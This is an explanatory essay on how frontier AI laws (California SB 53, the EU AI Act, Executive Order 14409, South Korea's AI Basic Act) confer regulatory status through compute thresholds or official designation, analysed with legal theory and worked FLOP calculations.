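# Automatic Triggers and Official Designation in the Regulation of Frontier AI Models

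## Regulatory status and the two ways a model can acquire it

Several laws now single out the most capable general-purpose AI models for special treatment, and each needs a way to determine which models qualify. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, automatically covers a general-purpose model once its training has used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, according to the law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). No official has to make a decision or even know that the model exists. Under the federal Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, a model becomes a "covered frontier model" when the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) determines that it is one, after consulting other officials, according to the order's text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation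 and Security* (2026).

### Status, duties and who bears them

A regulatory status is a legal classification of a model or developer to which a law attaches duties or powers. Examples are "frontier model" in California and "covered frontier model" in Washington. Developers of models with the same status can have different duties. California's SB 53 reserves its strictest rules for "large" frontier developers, those with revenue of $500 million or more (Maldonado, *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*). A start-up with less revenue that trained a model past 10^26 operations would have a frontier model under the law, but it would escape the main duties that the law firm ZwillGen lists for large developers, including publishing a safety framework, updating it every year and reporting assessments of catastrophic risk to the state.

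The federal status imposes no duties. Developers of covered frontier models may choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners. The order also bars interpreting this arrangement as authority for a mandatory licence.

A status can apply to a model or to the company behind it. California uses both, classifying the model as "frontier" and the company as "large". The difference matters when one company builds on another's model. South Korea's science ministry drafted a notice in 2026 that would place the full set of safety duties on any business that substantially changes an AI and so pushes it over the legal threshold. The software industry association BSA objected in a comment to the ministry. *「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안에 관한 의견서* (2026) argues that such a business cannot see the original model's training data or test results,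 while the original developer, whose model is still below the threshold, would have none of these duties.

### What the laws count

"Frontier model" has no single legal meaning. It refers to one of the most capable general-purpose AI models, but each law draws the line differently, often using its own term. The EU AI Act uses "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" (shortened here to "systemic-risk model"), and President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 used "dual-use foundation model". The Institute for Law & AI's paper *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* says these terms differ in meaning but address the same problem of models that can do a great many things, some of which their developers cannot readily foresee.

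Most of the laws identify such models by their training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication, on numbers stored in a form of scientific notation. A chip that performed a quadrillion operations per second would need about 3,200 years to reach 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), and ten thousand such chips would need nearly four months. FLOPS, by contrast, means operations *per second* and measures a chip's speed, whereas the laws count total operations, however long the training takes. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by a Washington think tank, mistakenly spells out the unit in the state laws as operations per second.

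Legislators chose compute because it tends to rise with a model's capabilities and because developers and regulators can measure and verify it. A developer can also estimate it before training starts, and so knows well before release whether a law will apply. The 10^26 figure comes from the Biden order. Maldonado notes that no model on the market had crossed it when the order adopted it.

### Trigger, designation and presumption

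A trigger is a rule that gives a model a regulatory status when stated conditions hold, without an official decision. If a condition is numerical, the threshold is the value at which it is met. SB 53's trigger, for example, applies to models that pass a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

New York and Illinois have copied California's threshold. New York's RAISE Act at first added a minimum compute cost of $100 million and also covered distilled models, which are smaller models that inherit much of a larger one's behaviour. Maldonado reports that amendments in March 2026 dropped both in favour of California's wording. According to 김 (2026), in *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산*, the act takes effect in 2027 and the state has already begun to register the companies concerned. Illinois SB 315 uses the same threshold but requires developers to bring in outside evaluators, which CSIS found to be optional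 in California and New York.

A designation, by contrast, is an official decision that gives a status to a named model or company. Executive Order 14409 appears to provide for designation, but its wording does not make clear whether the NSA Director rules on each model or only sets the score at which models qualify. The law firm Wilson Sonsini reads it as giving the Director the power to rule on each model.

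The EU AI Act joins the two routes through a presumption, which means that the authorities treat one fact as established once another is clear, unless the affected party disproves it. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American threshold, is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", which make it a systemic-risk model. The developer can attempt a rebuttal with evidence that the model is less capable than the most advanced models. The European Commission can also designate a model by decision, even if it is below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. 이 and 남 (2026) reported in *EU AI법 집행 본격화…"국내 영향 제한, 대응은 필수"* that the Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models have been in operation since August 2026.

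### South Korea: a number, two judgements and a question to the minister

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, has a trigger that combines a compute threshold with two other conditions. Article 32 covers AI systems whose training compute reaches a threshold set by presidential decree. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) and the law firm Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) both report that the decree sets this threshold at 10^26 FLOP. The system must also use state-of-the-art AI technology, and its risks must be of a kind that could broadly and seriously affect human life, physical safety or fundamental rights.

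A system must meet all three conditions. An operator (a term that in the Act includes companies that develop AI or offer products built on it) can count FLOP, but "state-of-the-art" and "seriously" require judgement. Article 32 names no official to make those judgements, so they seem to fall to the operator in the first instance. If its system qualifies, the operator must identify, assess and reduce the risks throughout the system's life, set up a process for handling accidents, and submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT.

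This is likely to affect few companies soon. Park observes that no Korean model had reached the threshold at the time of writing and that only a few American ones probably had. The ministry has also postponed most investigations and fines for at least a year, except in serious cases such as loss of life.

The threshold has not changed in its first months but may not last. The government approved a revised decree on July 14, 2026, but the changes summarized in *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026), by the news service MLex, concern public procurement and support for start-ups and vulnerable groups. BSA still gave the threshold as 10^26 that August. It expected a ministry study group to ask whether cumulative compute remains a suitable test, and whether the duties should apply to models or to the systems that companies build from them. The method for counting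 compute is also unsettled. The draft notice includes all computation related to training, including data preparation and later fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model), but lets operators exclude computation that did not materially improve performance. BSA complained that the draft does not define a material contribution.

The Act has a second status, "high-impact AI", which depends on what a system does rather than its size. In the translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), the term covers systems that could significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights and that operate in certain listed areas. These include energy supply, drinking water, medical devices, hiring, lending and the assessment of schoolchildren.

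Before offering a product, the operator must review for itself whether the system is high-impact. The minister becomes involved only if the operator asks for confirmation of the classification under Article 33, which it can support with documents such as an overview of the service. The minister must then respond, and may set up a specialised committee for advice. Article 32 has no matching procedure for large-scale systems, although two of its three conditions could raise just as much doubt.

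In its guideline, the ministry interprets the high-impact category narrowly. According to Park, the ministry has said that few uses apart from highly automated self-driving cars currently qualify. But ten months after the Act came into force, 김 (2026) reported in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* that there was still confusion over where the category ends and who has which duties.

| Regime | What gives the status | Who acts | Do duties follow? | Source |
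|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 FLOP | Developer counts; no official decision | Yes, the strictest only for large developers | Maldonado |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | Yes, from 2027 | Maldonado |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in California | Yes, including outside evaluation | CSIS |
| EU AI Act | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 FLOP, or a Commission decision | Developer may rebut; Commission may designate | Yes | *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* |
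| Executive Order 14409 | Determination that draws on a classified test of cyber capabilities | NSA Director, after consultation | No, participation is voluntary | Federal Register |
| South Korea, large-scale AI | 10^26 FLOP or more, plus two qualitative conditions | Operator assesses its own system | Yes, with a grace period | Shin & Kim |
| South Korea, high-impact AI | Significant potential effect in a listed area of use | Operator reviews; minister confirms on request | Yes, with a grace period | Park |

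### Four practical questions

The two routes differ in when the status begins, who must determine whether a model qualifies, what happens when someone makes a mistake, and how the status ends.

Under California's SB 53, a model acquires its regulatory status when the computation used to train it exceeds 10^26 operations, which may happen unnoticed during a training run. Orrick points out that the count also includes fine-tuning and other material modifications, so a model that finished its first training below the threshold can cross it later. A designation is dated to the day of the decision. Under Executive Order 14409, that day can come before release, because developers may, but need not, ask the government about models still under development.

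Whoever holds the evidence a law relies on has to determine whether a model is covered. California's rule relies on training records, which the developer already has. The federal order relies on a classified benchmark, and developers can see the results only to the extent that officials share them. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, noted that the order does not specify which factors will inform the determination or how much the public will learn about them. A company could therefore have a model close to the threshold and be unable to find out without approaching the government.

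The two routes also differ in who bears the consequences of an error. If a California developer miscounts and believes its model is just under the threshold, the model still has the status, and the developer is already in breach of any duty it has failed to perform. By contrast, if officials with the power to designate models overlook a dangerous one, it stays outside the regime and its developer has broken no rule.

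Even when everyone applies the test correctly, the test itself can pick out the wrong models. It can be over-inclusive, covering models that do not pose the risk, or under-inclusive, missing models that do. California's legislature anticipated under-inclusion in its findings, which appear in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025). It accepted that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that this may call for further legislation. The European Commission could designate such a model without waiting for a new law, though it might not choose the right ones.

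A model that has passed 10^26 operations stays a frontier model in California for as long as the definition stands, because a training run cannot be undone. According to Maldonado, SB 53 requires only that the definition be reassessed annually. In the EU, a developer can rebut the presumption, and the Commission can amend the threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. South Korea's government can change its threshold by decree. An authority that designates a model could presumably withdraw the designation, but Executive Order 14409 has no rule on withdrawal, expiry or review, so it is unclear how long a model stays a covered frontier model after newer models have overtaken it.

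## Status by rule and status by official act in legal theory

California's automatic trigger and Washington's reliance on a decision by the NSA Director are both established kinds of legal arrangement. People become heirs, debtors and citizens either automatically or by an official decision, and legal theorists have long argued about what must happen before someone has a legal status and what an official adds by confirming it.

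### Operative facts and official acts

The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld gave the subject its basic term, operative facts, in *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning* (1913). Operative facts are those that suffice, under the applicable rules, to create a legal relation, end one, or do both at once. For a contract, they are that both parties are old enough, one has made an offer, and the other has accepted it. Some are negative, such as the fact that the first party had not already withdrawn the offer. In Hohfeld's other main example, X assaults Y and puts Y in fear of bodily harm. Y immediately gains a privilege of self-defence and loses the duty not to use force against X, without having to wait for a judge.

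An evidential fact, by contrast, only gives someone a reason to infer another fact. Hohfeld thought lawyers seldom confused the two kinds of fact, except when dealing with written documents. If two people make a written contract in January and later go to court over it, the operative fact is that one party delivered the document to the other in January. The document produced in court is only evidence of what happened then, though it can look like the operative fact itself. Similarly, under a trigger, the operative fact is that training passed 10^26 FLOP, and the developer's log that an official reads months later is evidential.

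Where a law uses designation, the official's decision is itself one of the operative facts. A model may have every capability that worries the government, but its legal position does not change until the official designates it. Automatic triggers also depend on a rule and some facts, but those facts need not include an official decision.

Hohfeld matched every legal position with a correlative position held by someone else. The correlative of a power is a "liability", which here means that another person can change one's legal position, not that one owes a debt or is to blame. A company whose model an authority could designate tomorrow has a liability today, although it has no new duties yet, so its position differs from that of a company the law ignores. If the law allows the authority to designate only models that meet certain conditions, a company whose model does not meet them has an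 immunity.

Lawyers in continental Europe draw a related distinction between juridical facts and juridical acts. A juridical fact has legal consequences regardless of what anyone intended. For example, a death makes someone an heir, and a careless driver owes damages. A juridical act has legal consequences because the person performing it intends them, as when a tenant gives notice. *The Juridical Act*, a doctoral thesis from Maastricht University, bases its definition on this intention. An engineer who lets a training run continue past 10^26 operations presumably wants a better model, not a legal status, but the status follows anyway. An official who designates a model does so to bring about that status.

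*The Juridical Act as a Speech Act in the World of Law* distinguishes two steps. Someone says or writes something that counts as a juridical act, and the act then has its legal consequences. A designation can therefore fail at the first step. If the wrong official signed a determination under Executive Order 14409, it would presumably not count as a juridical act, however dangerous the model was. An automatic trigger requires no such act, so nobody can defeat it by pointing to a procedural defect.

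The Dutch legal theorist Jaap Hage treats legislation as a way of building a "world of law". In *Conceptual Tools for Legislators Part 2*, he compares the role of legal rules in that world to the role of causal laws in the physical world. The comparison fits automatic triggers well because the legal consequence follows from the triggering fact whether or not anyone is watching. It is less apt in that a legislature can repeal a rule or add an exception to it.

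In his lecture "Law as Institutional Fact" (1973), the Scottish legal philosopher Neil MacCormick argued that legal institutions such as contracts and trusts depend on three sets of rules. Institutive rules determine what brings a particular contract or trust into existence, consequential rules determine what rights and duties follow from its existence, and terminative rules determine what ends it. The choice between a trigger and a designation concerns only the institutive rule. Two legislatures could impose identical duties and still disagree about how a model becomes subject to them. In MacCormick's terms, Executive Order 14409 has an institutive rule, but it has no terminative rule and no consequential rule that imposes duties on developers.

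### Declaring a rule once and deciding each case

A rule passed in 2025 can give a status to a model that nobody had then designed. The American philosopher John Searle developed an account of how this is possible as part of a larger theory of money, marriage and government. In *Human Social Reality and Language*, he claims that all such institutions are created and maintained by declarations, which are utterances that make something true by representing it as true. For example, the chair can adjourn a meeting by saying "the meeting is adjourned". Yet Searle also observes that he counts as a citizen of the United States because he satisfies certain conditions, and in such a case there may be no declaration about the particular person.

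Searle's book *Making the Social World* (2010) treats a rule that confers status automatically as a "standing declaration". The legislature makes the declaration once, and everything that later meets the conditions has the status. On this reading, California declared in September 2025 that every general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP is a frontier model. Other statuses need a separate declaration each time, as when a judge sentences a particular defendant.

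Tsohatzidis, reviewing Searle's *Making the Social World*, objects that a standing declaration creates only the conditions for a status, not the status itself. A community can have a complete set of rules on divorce and no divorced people. What later satisfies a rule is often not a declaration. An employer can dismiss someone by saying "you are fired", but nobody can go on strike or spend money just by saying so. Searle himself had written in 1995 that a player cannot score a touchdown by announcing one.

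The objection is serious for Searle, who wanted a single mechanism behind every institution, but it sharpens the distinction between triggers and designations. Training a model past a threshold is like scoring a touchdown, because a developer cannot do it by announcing it or undo it by denying it. A designation is like a dismissal, which takes effect once the right person says the right words.

Searle holds that a status depends on people's collective acceptance, but they can accept a rule that confers the status without knowing about every item it covers. In *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), he gives the example of a dollar bill that falls from the printing press into a crack in the floor. No one ever uses it or thinks of it as money, but it is money because people accept the rule for bills of that kind. An unreported model above the threshold would be a frontier model for the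 same reason.

The philosopher Ásta is more interested in statuses that depend on a judgement about the individual case. She calls a property "conferred" if something has it because of somebody's attitude or decision. Her best-known example is a baseball umpire who calls a strike. As Vaidya and Wallner (2024), in *Conferralism*, explain, the umpire is trying to track a physical fact, namely whether the ball travelled through the strike zone. But if the ball missed the zone and the umpire calls a strike, the pitch is a strike, even if everyone else agrees that it should not have been. (Baseball now has video review, but then the reviewers' verdict is final, so the structure is the same.)

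Ásta uses the term "base property" for whatever the decision-maker is trying to track. A full description of a conferred property includes the property itself, who confers it, the act or attitude that confers it, the conditions under which they do so, and the base property, if any, that they are trying to track. Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA Director confers the property of being a covered frontier model by making a determination, and the base property is apparently a high level of cyber capability.

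If an authority designates a model that lacks the base property, the model still has the status, just as a pitch outside the strike zone is still a strike if the umpire calls it one. Under an automatic trigger, a model has the status exactly when it meets the legal condition.

### Declaratory and constitutive acts

Officials often issue decisions that record an existing status. Lawyers call these decisions declaratory, and they call decisions that create a status constitutive.

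The standard example of a declaratory act comes from refugee law. Under the 1951 Refugee Convention, a refugee is, in outline, someone outside their own country who has a well-founded fear of persecution there for reasons such as race, religion or political opinion. Paragraph 28 of the *Handbook on Procedures and Criteria for Determining Refugee Status* (2019), a guide for governments from the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, states that people are refugees as soon as they meet these criteria, which necessarily happens before their status is formally determined. The Handbook adds that a person "is recognized because he is a refugee" and does not become one through recognition.

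Applying the criteria requires judgment. Officials first establish the facts and then apply the definition to them. They have to decide whether the applicant is really afraid, partly by assessing the applicant's personality and credibility, and whether conditions in the country of origin justify the fear. Two careful officials could disagree, but on UNHCR's account both are trying to find out whether the applicant was already a refugee before the assessment began.

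A status can arise automatically, without an official decision, even if its conditions call for judgement. South Korea's Article 32, for instance, sets vague conditions but names no official to apply them. A law could also require official designation before meeting a simple numerical threshold had any effect. How precise a condition should be, which economists study as the choice between rules and standards, is therefore a separate question from who has to act.

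UNHCR also describes a procedure for emergencies in which so many people flee at once that officials cannot examine each case. Authorities then presume that every member of the group is a refugee unless there is evidence to the contrary. This speeds up the decision without changing the definition of a refugee. The EU AI Act attaches a similar presumption to training compute.

British law grants citizenship both by rule and by official act. A child born in the United Kingdom to a British parent is a citizen from birth, and a passport issued later is only proof of that status. A foreign adult who has lived in the country for the required number of years, passed the language test and kept a clean record remains a foreigner until naturalisation takes effect, however long ago they met the requirements. Under the British Nationality Act 1981, the Home Secretary "may, if he thinks fit" grant a certificate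 of naturalisation to someone who meets the requirements.

To tell whether an official act records a status or creates it, it helps to ask what the legal position would be if the official never acted. Recognising a refugee records a status, because the person would still be a refugee without it, though perhaps one without papers. Naturalisation creates a status, because the applicant would otherwise remain a foreigner. The word a statute uses for the decision is a less reliable guide. Under the EU AI Act, it is unclear whether designating a model that already has high-impact capabilities records its status or creates it.

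### Is a trigger idle until an official applies it?

A sceptic might say that these distinctions make no practical difference. Suppose a developer trains a model past California's threshold and tells nobody. Nothing happens as a result. If the case ever reaches court, the judges will decide whether the model passed the threshold, and their answer will stand unless a higher court corrects it, even if they have added up the figures wrongly. On this view, the model acquires its status when an official applies the rule, and a trigger is merely a designation that has not happened yet. Baseball seems to support the sceptic, since the umpire's call prevails even when it conflicts with the written definition of the strike zone.

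The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used a general form of this argument against the theory that the law is whatever the courts say it is. In "Formalism and Rule-Scepticism", the seventh chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he described a game whose players at first keep score themselves by applying the scoring rule, and mostly agree. Later they appoint a scorer whose rulings are final. If the scorer makes an honest mistake, or is drunk, and records a run when the batsman never moved, the run still counts.

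Hart concedes that, in one sense, the score is what the scorer says it is. But the scoring rule has not changed and the scorer has a duty to apply it, so the rulings are final but can still be wrong. Hart contrasts this with a game he calls "scorer's discretion", in which the scorer could never be wrong because the only rule is that the score is whatever the scorer chooses.

In an ordinary game, a player who says "we are two runs ahead" is unofficially applying the scoring rule, whereas in the game of scorer's discretion the player could only be predicting what the scorer will say. Similarly, a lawyer advising a Californian developer can ask the engineers for the total compute, compare it with 10^26 and reach a legal conclusion, but a lawyer advising on Executive Order 14409 can do little more than predict what the NSA Director will decide.

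Hart also argued that if a statement about the law were only a prediction of an official decision, a judge who wanted to know the law would have to predict their own ruling. An authority asking whether a model passed the threshold last spring instead checks the records and the statute, as the developer could have done.

South Korea comes close to testing whether the status exists only through enforcement. During the science ministry's grace period, an operator that ignores Article 32 can expect few consequences, yet the software association BSA has argued with the ministry over which operations count towards the threshold. Companies would have little reason to care about the status yet if it depended on enforcement. The dispute is partly preparation for future fines, but it makes sense only if both sides assume that a count can be right or wrong before any official has ruled on it.

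Hart's answer depends on what he calls a "core of settled meaning", but every rule also has a margin where its meaning is open. He never denied that officials make law in that margin. According to *Hart on Judicial Discretion*, he still held in the postscript to the 1994 edition of his book that judges have a limited power to create law in cases that existing law does not regulate.

The range of borderline cases around a compute threshold can be wide. A Korean system with 0.9 × 10^26 operations of main training and 0.2 × 10^26 of data preparation is above the threshold, at 1.1 × 10^26, only if the preparation counts. That depends on what a material contribution is, which the ministry's draft notice does not define. There may be no correct answer until the ministry or a court gives one, and the ruling would then be partly constitutive even if the official wrote it as a finding of fact. The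 sceptic is right about such cases, but a system with 5 × 10^26 operations of main training is above the threshold whether or not data preparation counts.

A wrong ruling that nobody can appeal is another hard case. Suppose a court finally holds that a model passed the threshold when it did not. Hart can correctly say that the court was wrong under the statute. But the developer must now treat the model as covered, so the ruling has the same practical effect as a constitutive act. Hart thought that a game could survive occasional wrong rulings by its scorer. If they became frequent, or if the scorer openly rejected the rule, either the players would stop accepting the rulings or they would be playing a different game. An authority that regularly treated models at half the threshold as covered would in effect have replaced the automatic trigger with designation, even if the statute had not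 changed.

The analogy with a game is weakest on evidence. Hart's players can all see whether the batsman ran, but usually only an AI developer can see its training records, so rivals, journalists and officials cannot check for themselves whether a model has met the trigger. The model can still have the status, as Searle's lost dollar bill suggests, but the trigger guides conduct only if the developer applies it honestly or the law requires the developer to show others its figures.

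### Conditions on designation

A trigger seldom works entirely without officials, and officials seldom have a completely free choice when they designate something. A statute normally tells them what to look for and whom they must consult. Philosophy offers examples of freer choice. Searle describes colleagues who start treating someone called Sally as the boss, with no rule about who may be boss. In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Euthyphro holds that an act is pious because the gods love it, and Vaidya and Wallner point out that on this view the gods are not trying to track anything.

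Such conditions can bind an authority to different degrees. If a law provides that the authority *may* designate a model *only if* it has certain capabilities, the conditions protect developers whose models lack them, but the authority can still decline to designate a model that qualifies. British naturalisation has this form. If the law provides that the authority *must* designate every model that has the capabilities, it has no choice once it has established the facts. The second version comes close to a trigger, but the status still begins on the day of the decision, and the authority, not the developer, is at fault for any delay.

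Conditions also give a court something to review, because a developer can argue that its model does not meet them. Executive Order 14409 uses a classified benchmark and unspecified factors, which brings it closer than most schemes to scorer's discretion, where the score is whatever the scorer says it is. However, the Director can still misread the test results. Because participation is voluntary, a mistaken determination harms a developer much less than it would under a law that imposed duties.

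### A model that nobody reported

Suppose a law attaches safety duties to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. A company's training run passes that figure in March, but the company does not report it, and the authority learns of it only in September. Whether the model was subject to the law during the summer depends on how the law confers the status. The law may use a pure trigger, have the authority confirm the status by a declaratory decision, or allow only a constitutive decision to create it.

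| Question | Trigger | Declaratory decision in September | Constitutive decision in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did the status begin? | March | March | September |
| Who had to determine it? | The developer, in March | The developer in March; the authority confirms it later | The authority |
| Can the authority penalise the developer for neglecting the safety duties in the summer? | Yes, if any fell due | Yes, unless the law delays the duties until confirmation | No |
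| What if the September count is wrong and training never passed the threshold? | The model never had the status | The model never had the status, but the developer may have to get the decision corrected | The model has the status until someone withdraws or annuls the decision |
| What if the developer deleted the model in August? | Earlier breaches remain | Earlier breaches remain | There is no model left to designate |

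Under the trigger, the company had the duties all summer, even though it said nothing. The authority's discovery in September, like the contract in the courtroom in Hohfeld's example, is evidence of an event that had already changed the company's legal position.

A company may avoid a fine even if its model had the status throughout. If the law punishes only deliberate breaches, a company that miscounted its training compute in good faith may not be liable. Each duty also has its own deadline. A company that must publish a safety report before release has not broken that duty in July if it plans to release the model in November. And a company whose compute total depended on an unsettled question, such as whether data preparation counts, could reasonably complain that it had no fair warning.

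The declaratory decision leads to the same date, but legislators can either let the duties run from March or keep March as the start of the status and delay the duties until the company receives the decision. Refugee law is an imperfect guide here because backdated recognition generally helps a refugee, who can say that the state owed protection all along, while the same reasoning leads to penalties for an AI developer. A court may therefore want clearer words in the statute before it applies that reasoning to developers.

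If the decision is constitutive, the model was outside the regime until September. The company knew that the model had passed 10^26 operations, and perhaps that the authority would have acted at once if it had known, but neither fact brought the model into the regime. In Hohfeld's terms, the company had a liability to designation over the summer but none of the duties that designation brings. The authority could try to backdate its decision to March, but this would mean penalising the company for not performing duties it did not have at the time. Many legal systems forbid retroactive punishment, at least in criminal law.

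A legislature that prefers designation can still penalize the company's silence by adding a separate duty to report any model that passes the threshold. That duty would arise automatically in March, making it a limited automatic trigger within a system of designation. In September the authority could fine the company for failing to report the model, but not for operating it all summer without the required safeguards. If the company had deleted the model in August, it could be fined only for failing to report it.

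## How an automatic compute trigger works

Under California's SB 53, a company must determine for itself which operations count toward the threshold of 10^26, whether a model exceeds it and which duties follow. The company does not have to tell the state when a model passes the threshold. The text of the act in AGORA, the Emerging Technology Observatory's archive of AI laws, answers some of these questions and leaves others to the developer's interpretation. New York and Illinois use the same threshold, so developers there will face similar problems.

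### What the developer counts

SB 53 applies only to foundation models, meaning models trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A system that can only forecast the weather falls outside the act, however much compute was used to train it. The developer counts "integer or floating-point operations", and each operation counts equally. Training with less precise numbers to save money therefore does not lower the count.

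Developers usually estimate the total with a simple formula:

C = 6ND

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the short pieces of text, often parts of words, that it learns from. To process one token, the model performs two operations for each active parameter: it multiplies the parameter by another number and adds the result to a running total. Training then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations per parameter.

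For a model with 400 billion active parameters and 40 trillion training tokens, the formula gives:

C = 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25

The model is 4% short of the threshold. Suppose the company then fine-tunes it on examples of good answers and applies reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and software rewards successful attempts. If this further training takes 6 × 10^24 operations, the total rises to 1.02 × 10^26, 2% above the threshold.

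Later training is only about 6% of the total compute, but SB 53 counts it, so this model is a frontier model. Under a law that counted only the original run, this model would have no special status. A developer could avoid such a law by stopping the first run just short of 10^26 operations and doing the rest of the work as "fine-tuning".

N counts only active parameters. Many large models consist of sub-networks, only a few of which process any given token. If a model has two trillion parameters but uses 400 billion of them for each token, N is 400 billion. A lawyer who used the two-trillion figure from a press release would get 4.8 × 10^26, which is five times too high.

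This close to the threshold, small differences in method can change whether a model crosses it. The formula leaves out some work, such as comparing the tokens in a long document with one another. It also assumes that the chips perform each calculation once, but developers often discard intermediate results to save memory and recalculate them later. If the company repeated the whole forward calculation, its chips would perform about 8ND operations, or 1.28 × 10^26 for the first run alone. The repeated operations count on a literal reading of SB 53, because the company used them to train the model. But the act does not address this case, and an engineer might reasonably think that a way of saving memory should not change a model's legal status.

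Reinforcement learning raises a similar problem. Generating an attempt takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and learning from it takes about six. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model generates 4 trillion tokens of attempts, and the company trains it on the best 1 trillion. Generation takes 3.2 × 10^24 operations and learning takes 2.4 × 10^24. Counting both brings the total to 1.016 × 10^26, but counting only the learning leaves it at 9.84 × 10^25. The generation probably counts, since SB 53 includes computing "for" reinforcement learning, and reinforcement learning requires attempts to reward.

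The definition also has no rule for abandoned training runs, or for the compute used to train a larger model whose outputs the company used as training data. A provision on distilled models that New York dropped would have covered some models trained on such outputs.

### Building on another company's model

Suppose instead that the first company publishes its model after using 9.6 × 10^25 operations, and a second company does the further training with 6 × 10^24. The count includes the original run, so the resulting model appears to be a frontier model. But SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough compute on the model to reach the threshold, and neither company used that much on its own. On this reading, the model would have no frontier developer, and because the act places its duties on developers, no one would have duties under it.

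A court might instead attribute all of the compute to the company that took the model past the threshold, much as South Korea's draft notice would. California's wording probably avoids the unfairness that BSA saw in that approach, but it leaves a loophole that two cooperating companies could exploit.

### When the status begins

A model becomes a frontier model when its operation count passes 10^26, but its developer can become a frontier developer months earlier. SB 53's definition of a frontier developer includes a person who has "initiated the training" of a frontier model and "intends to use" enough compute. A company that starts a planned run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations is therefore a frontier developer from the first day of training.

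The date therefore depends partly on the company's plans, which an investigator would have to reconstruct from budgets, chip reservations and training schedules. If the company with the 400-billion-parameter model planned the later training from the start, it became a frontier developer when the first run began. If it decided on the later training only after seeing the first results, it became one when that training began. SB 53 has no rule for a company that abandons its plan halfway. Presumably the company loses the status, because it has not used the compute and no longer intends to.

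The early status matters most to employees. SB 53 forbids a frontier developer to retaliate against certain staff who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. In outline, a catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Under the whistleblower provisions, the risk can come from any foundation model, but elsewhere in the act it must come from a frontier model. A safety researcher could therefore report a danger when the model's training had used only 5 × 10^25 operations, and be protected from dismissal for doing so.

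### What the developer then has to do

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a short transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model. The report covers basics such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions on those uses. Lending the model to an outside tester does not count as deployment. The developer must also report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that causes death or injury, to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.

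The stricter duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk in its transparency reports. It must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, normally every three months.

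A company's duties can therefore change even if its models do not. Suppose a start-up trains a frontier model in 2026 and has revenues of $400 million that year and $700 million in 2027. On January 1, 2028, it becomes a large frontier developer and must have a safety framework immediately, because SB 53 allows no grace period. If its revenue falls below $500 million in 2028, it stops being a large developer on January 1, 2029. A small laboratory owned by a large corporation counts as large from the start, because its owner's revenue is included.

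Revenue also determines who can be fined. The act's civil penalty, up to $1 million per violation, applies only to large frontier developers, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. A smaller frontier developer that never publishes its transparency report breaks the law but does not risk that penalty.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The three laws use the same compute threshold but impose different duties. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, she announced a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with California's usual 15 days. Illinois also requires outside evaluation. A developer could use one compute count for all three states, but it would need a separate compliance calendar for each.

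### How "or" widens a trigger and "and" narrows it

SB 53's definition is simpler than several that came before it. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 had two definitions of a "dual-use foundation model". The main one, which *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* quotes in full, covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. A company could not easily tell in advance whether its model would meet this definition.

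The Department of Commerce was to write precise technical conditions for the order's reporting requirements. Until it did, the requirements covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or with more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences, such as DNA. The second threshold, a thousand times lower, added small specialised models that the first would have missed. Like California's later rule on intention, the order also required reports from companies "demonstrating an intent to develop" a covered model. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

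California's legislature tried joining conditions with both "or" and "and" in different versions of SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The version that the state senate passed in May 2024 covered a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, *or* with enough compute that it could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a model trained with that much in 2024. The second condition was meant to catch capable models that a fixed number can miss as developers learn to get more from the same amount of compute (a problem that the next section examines).

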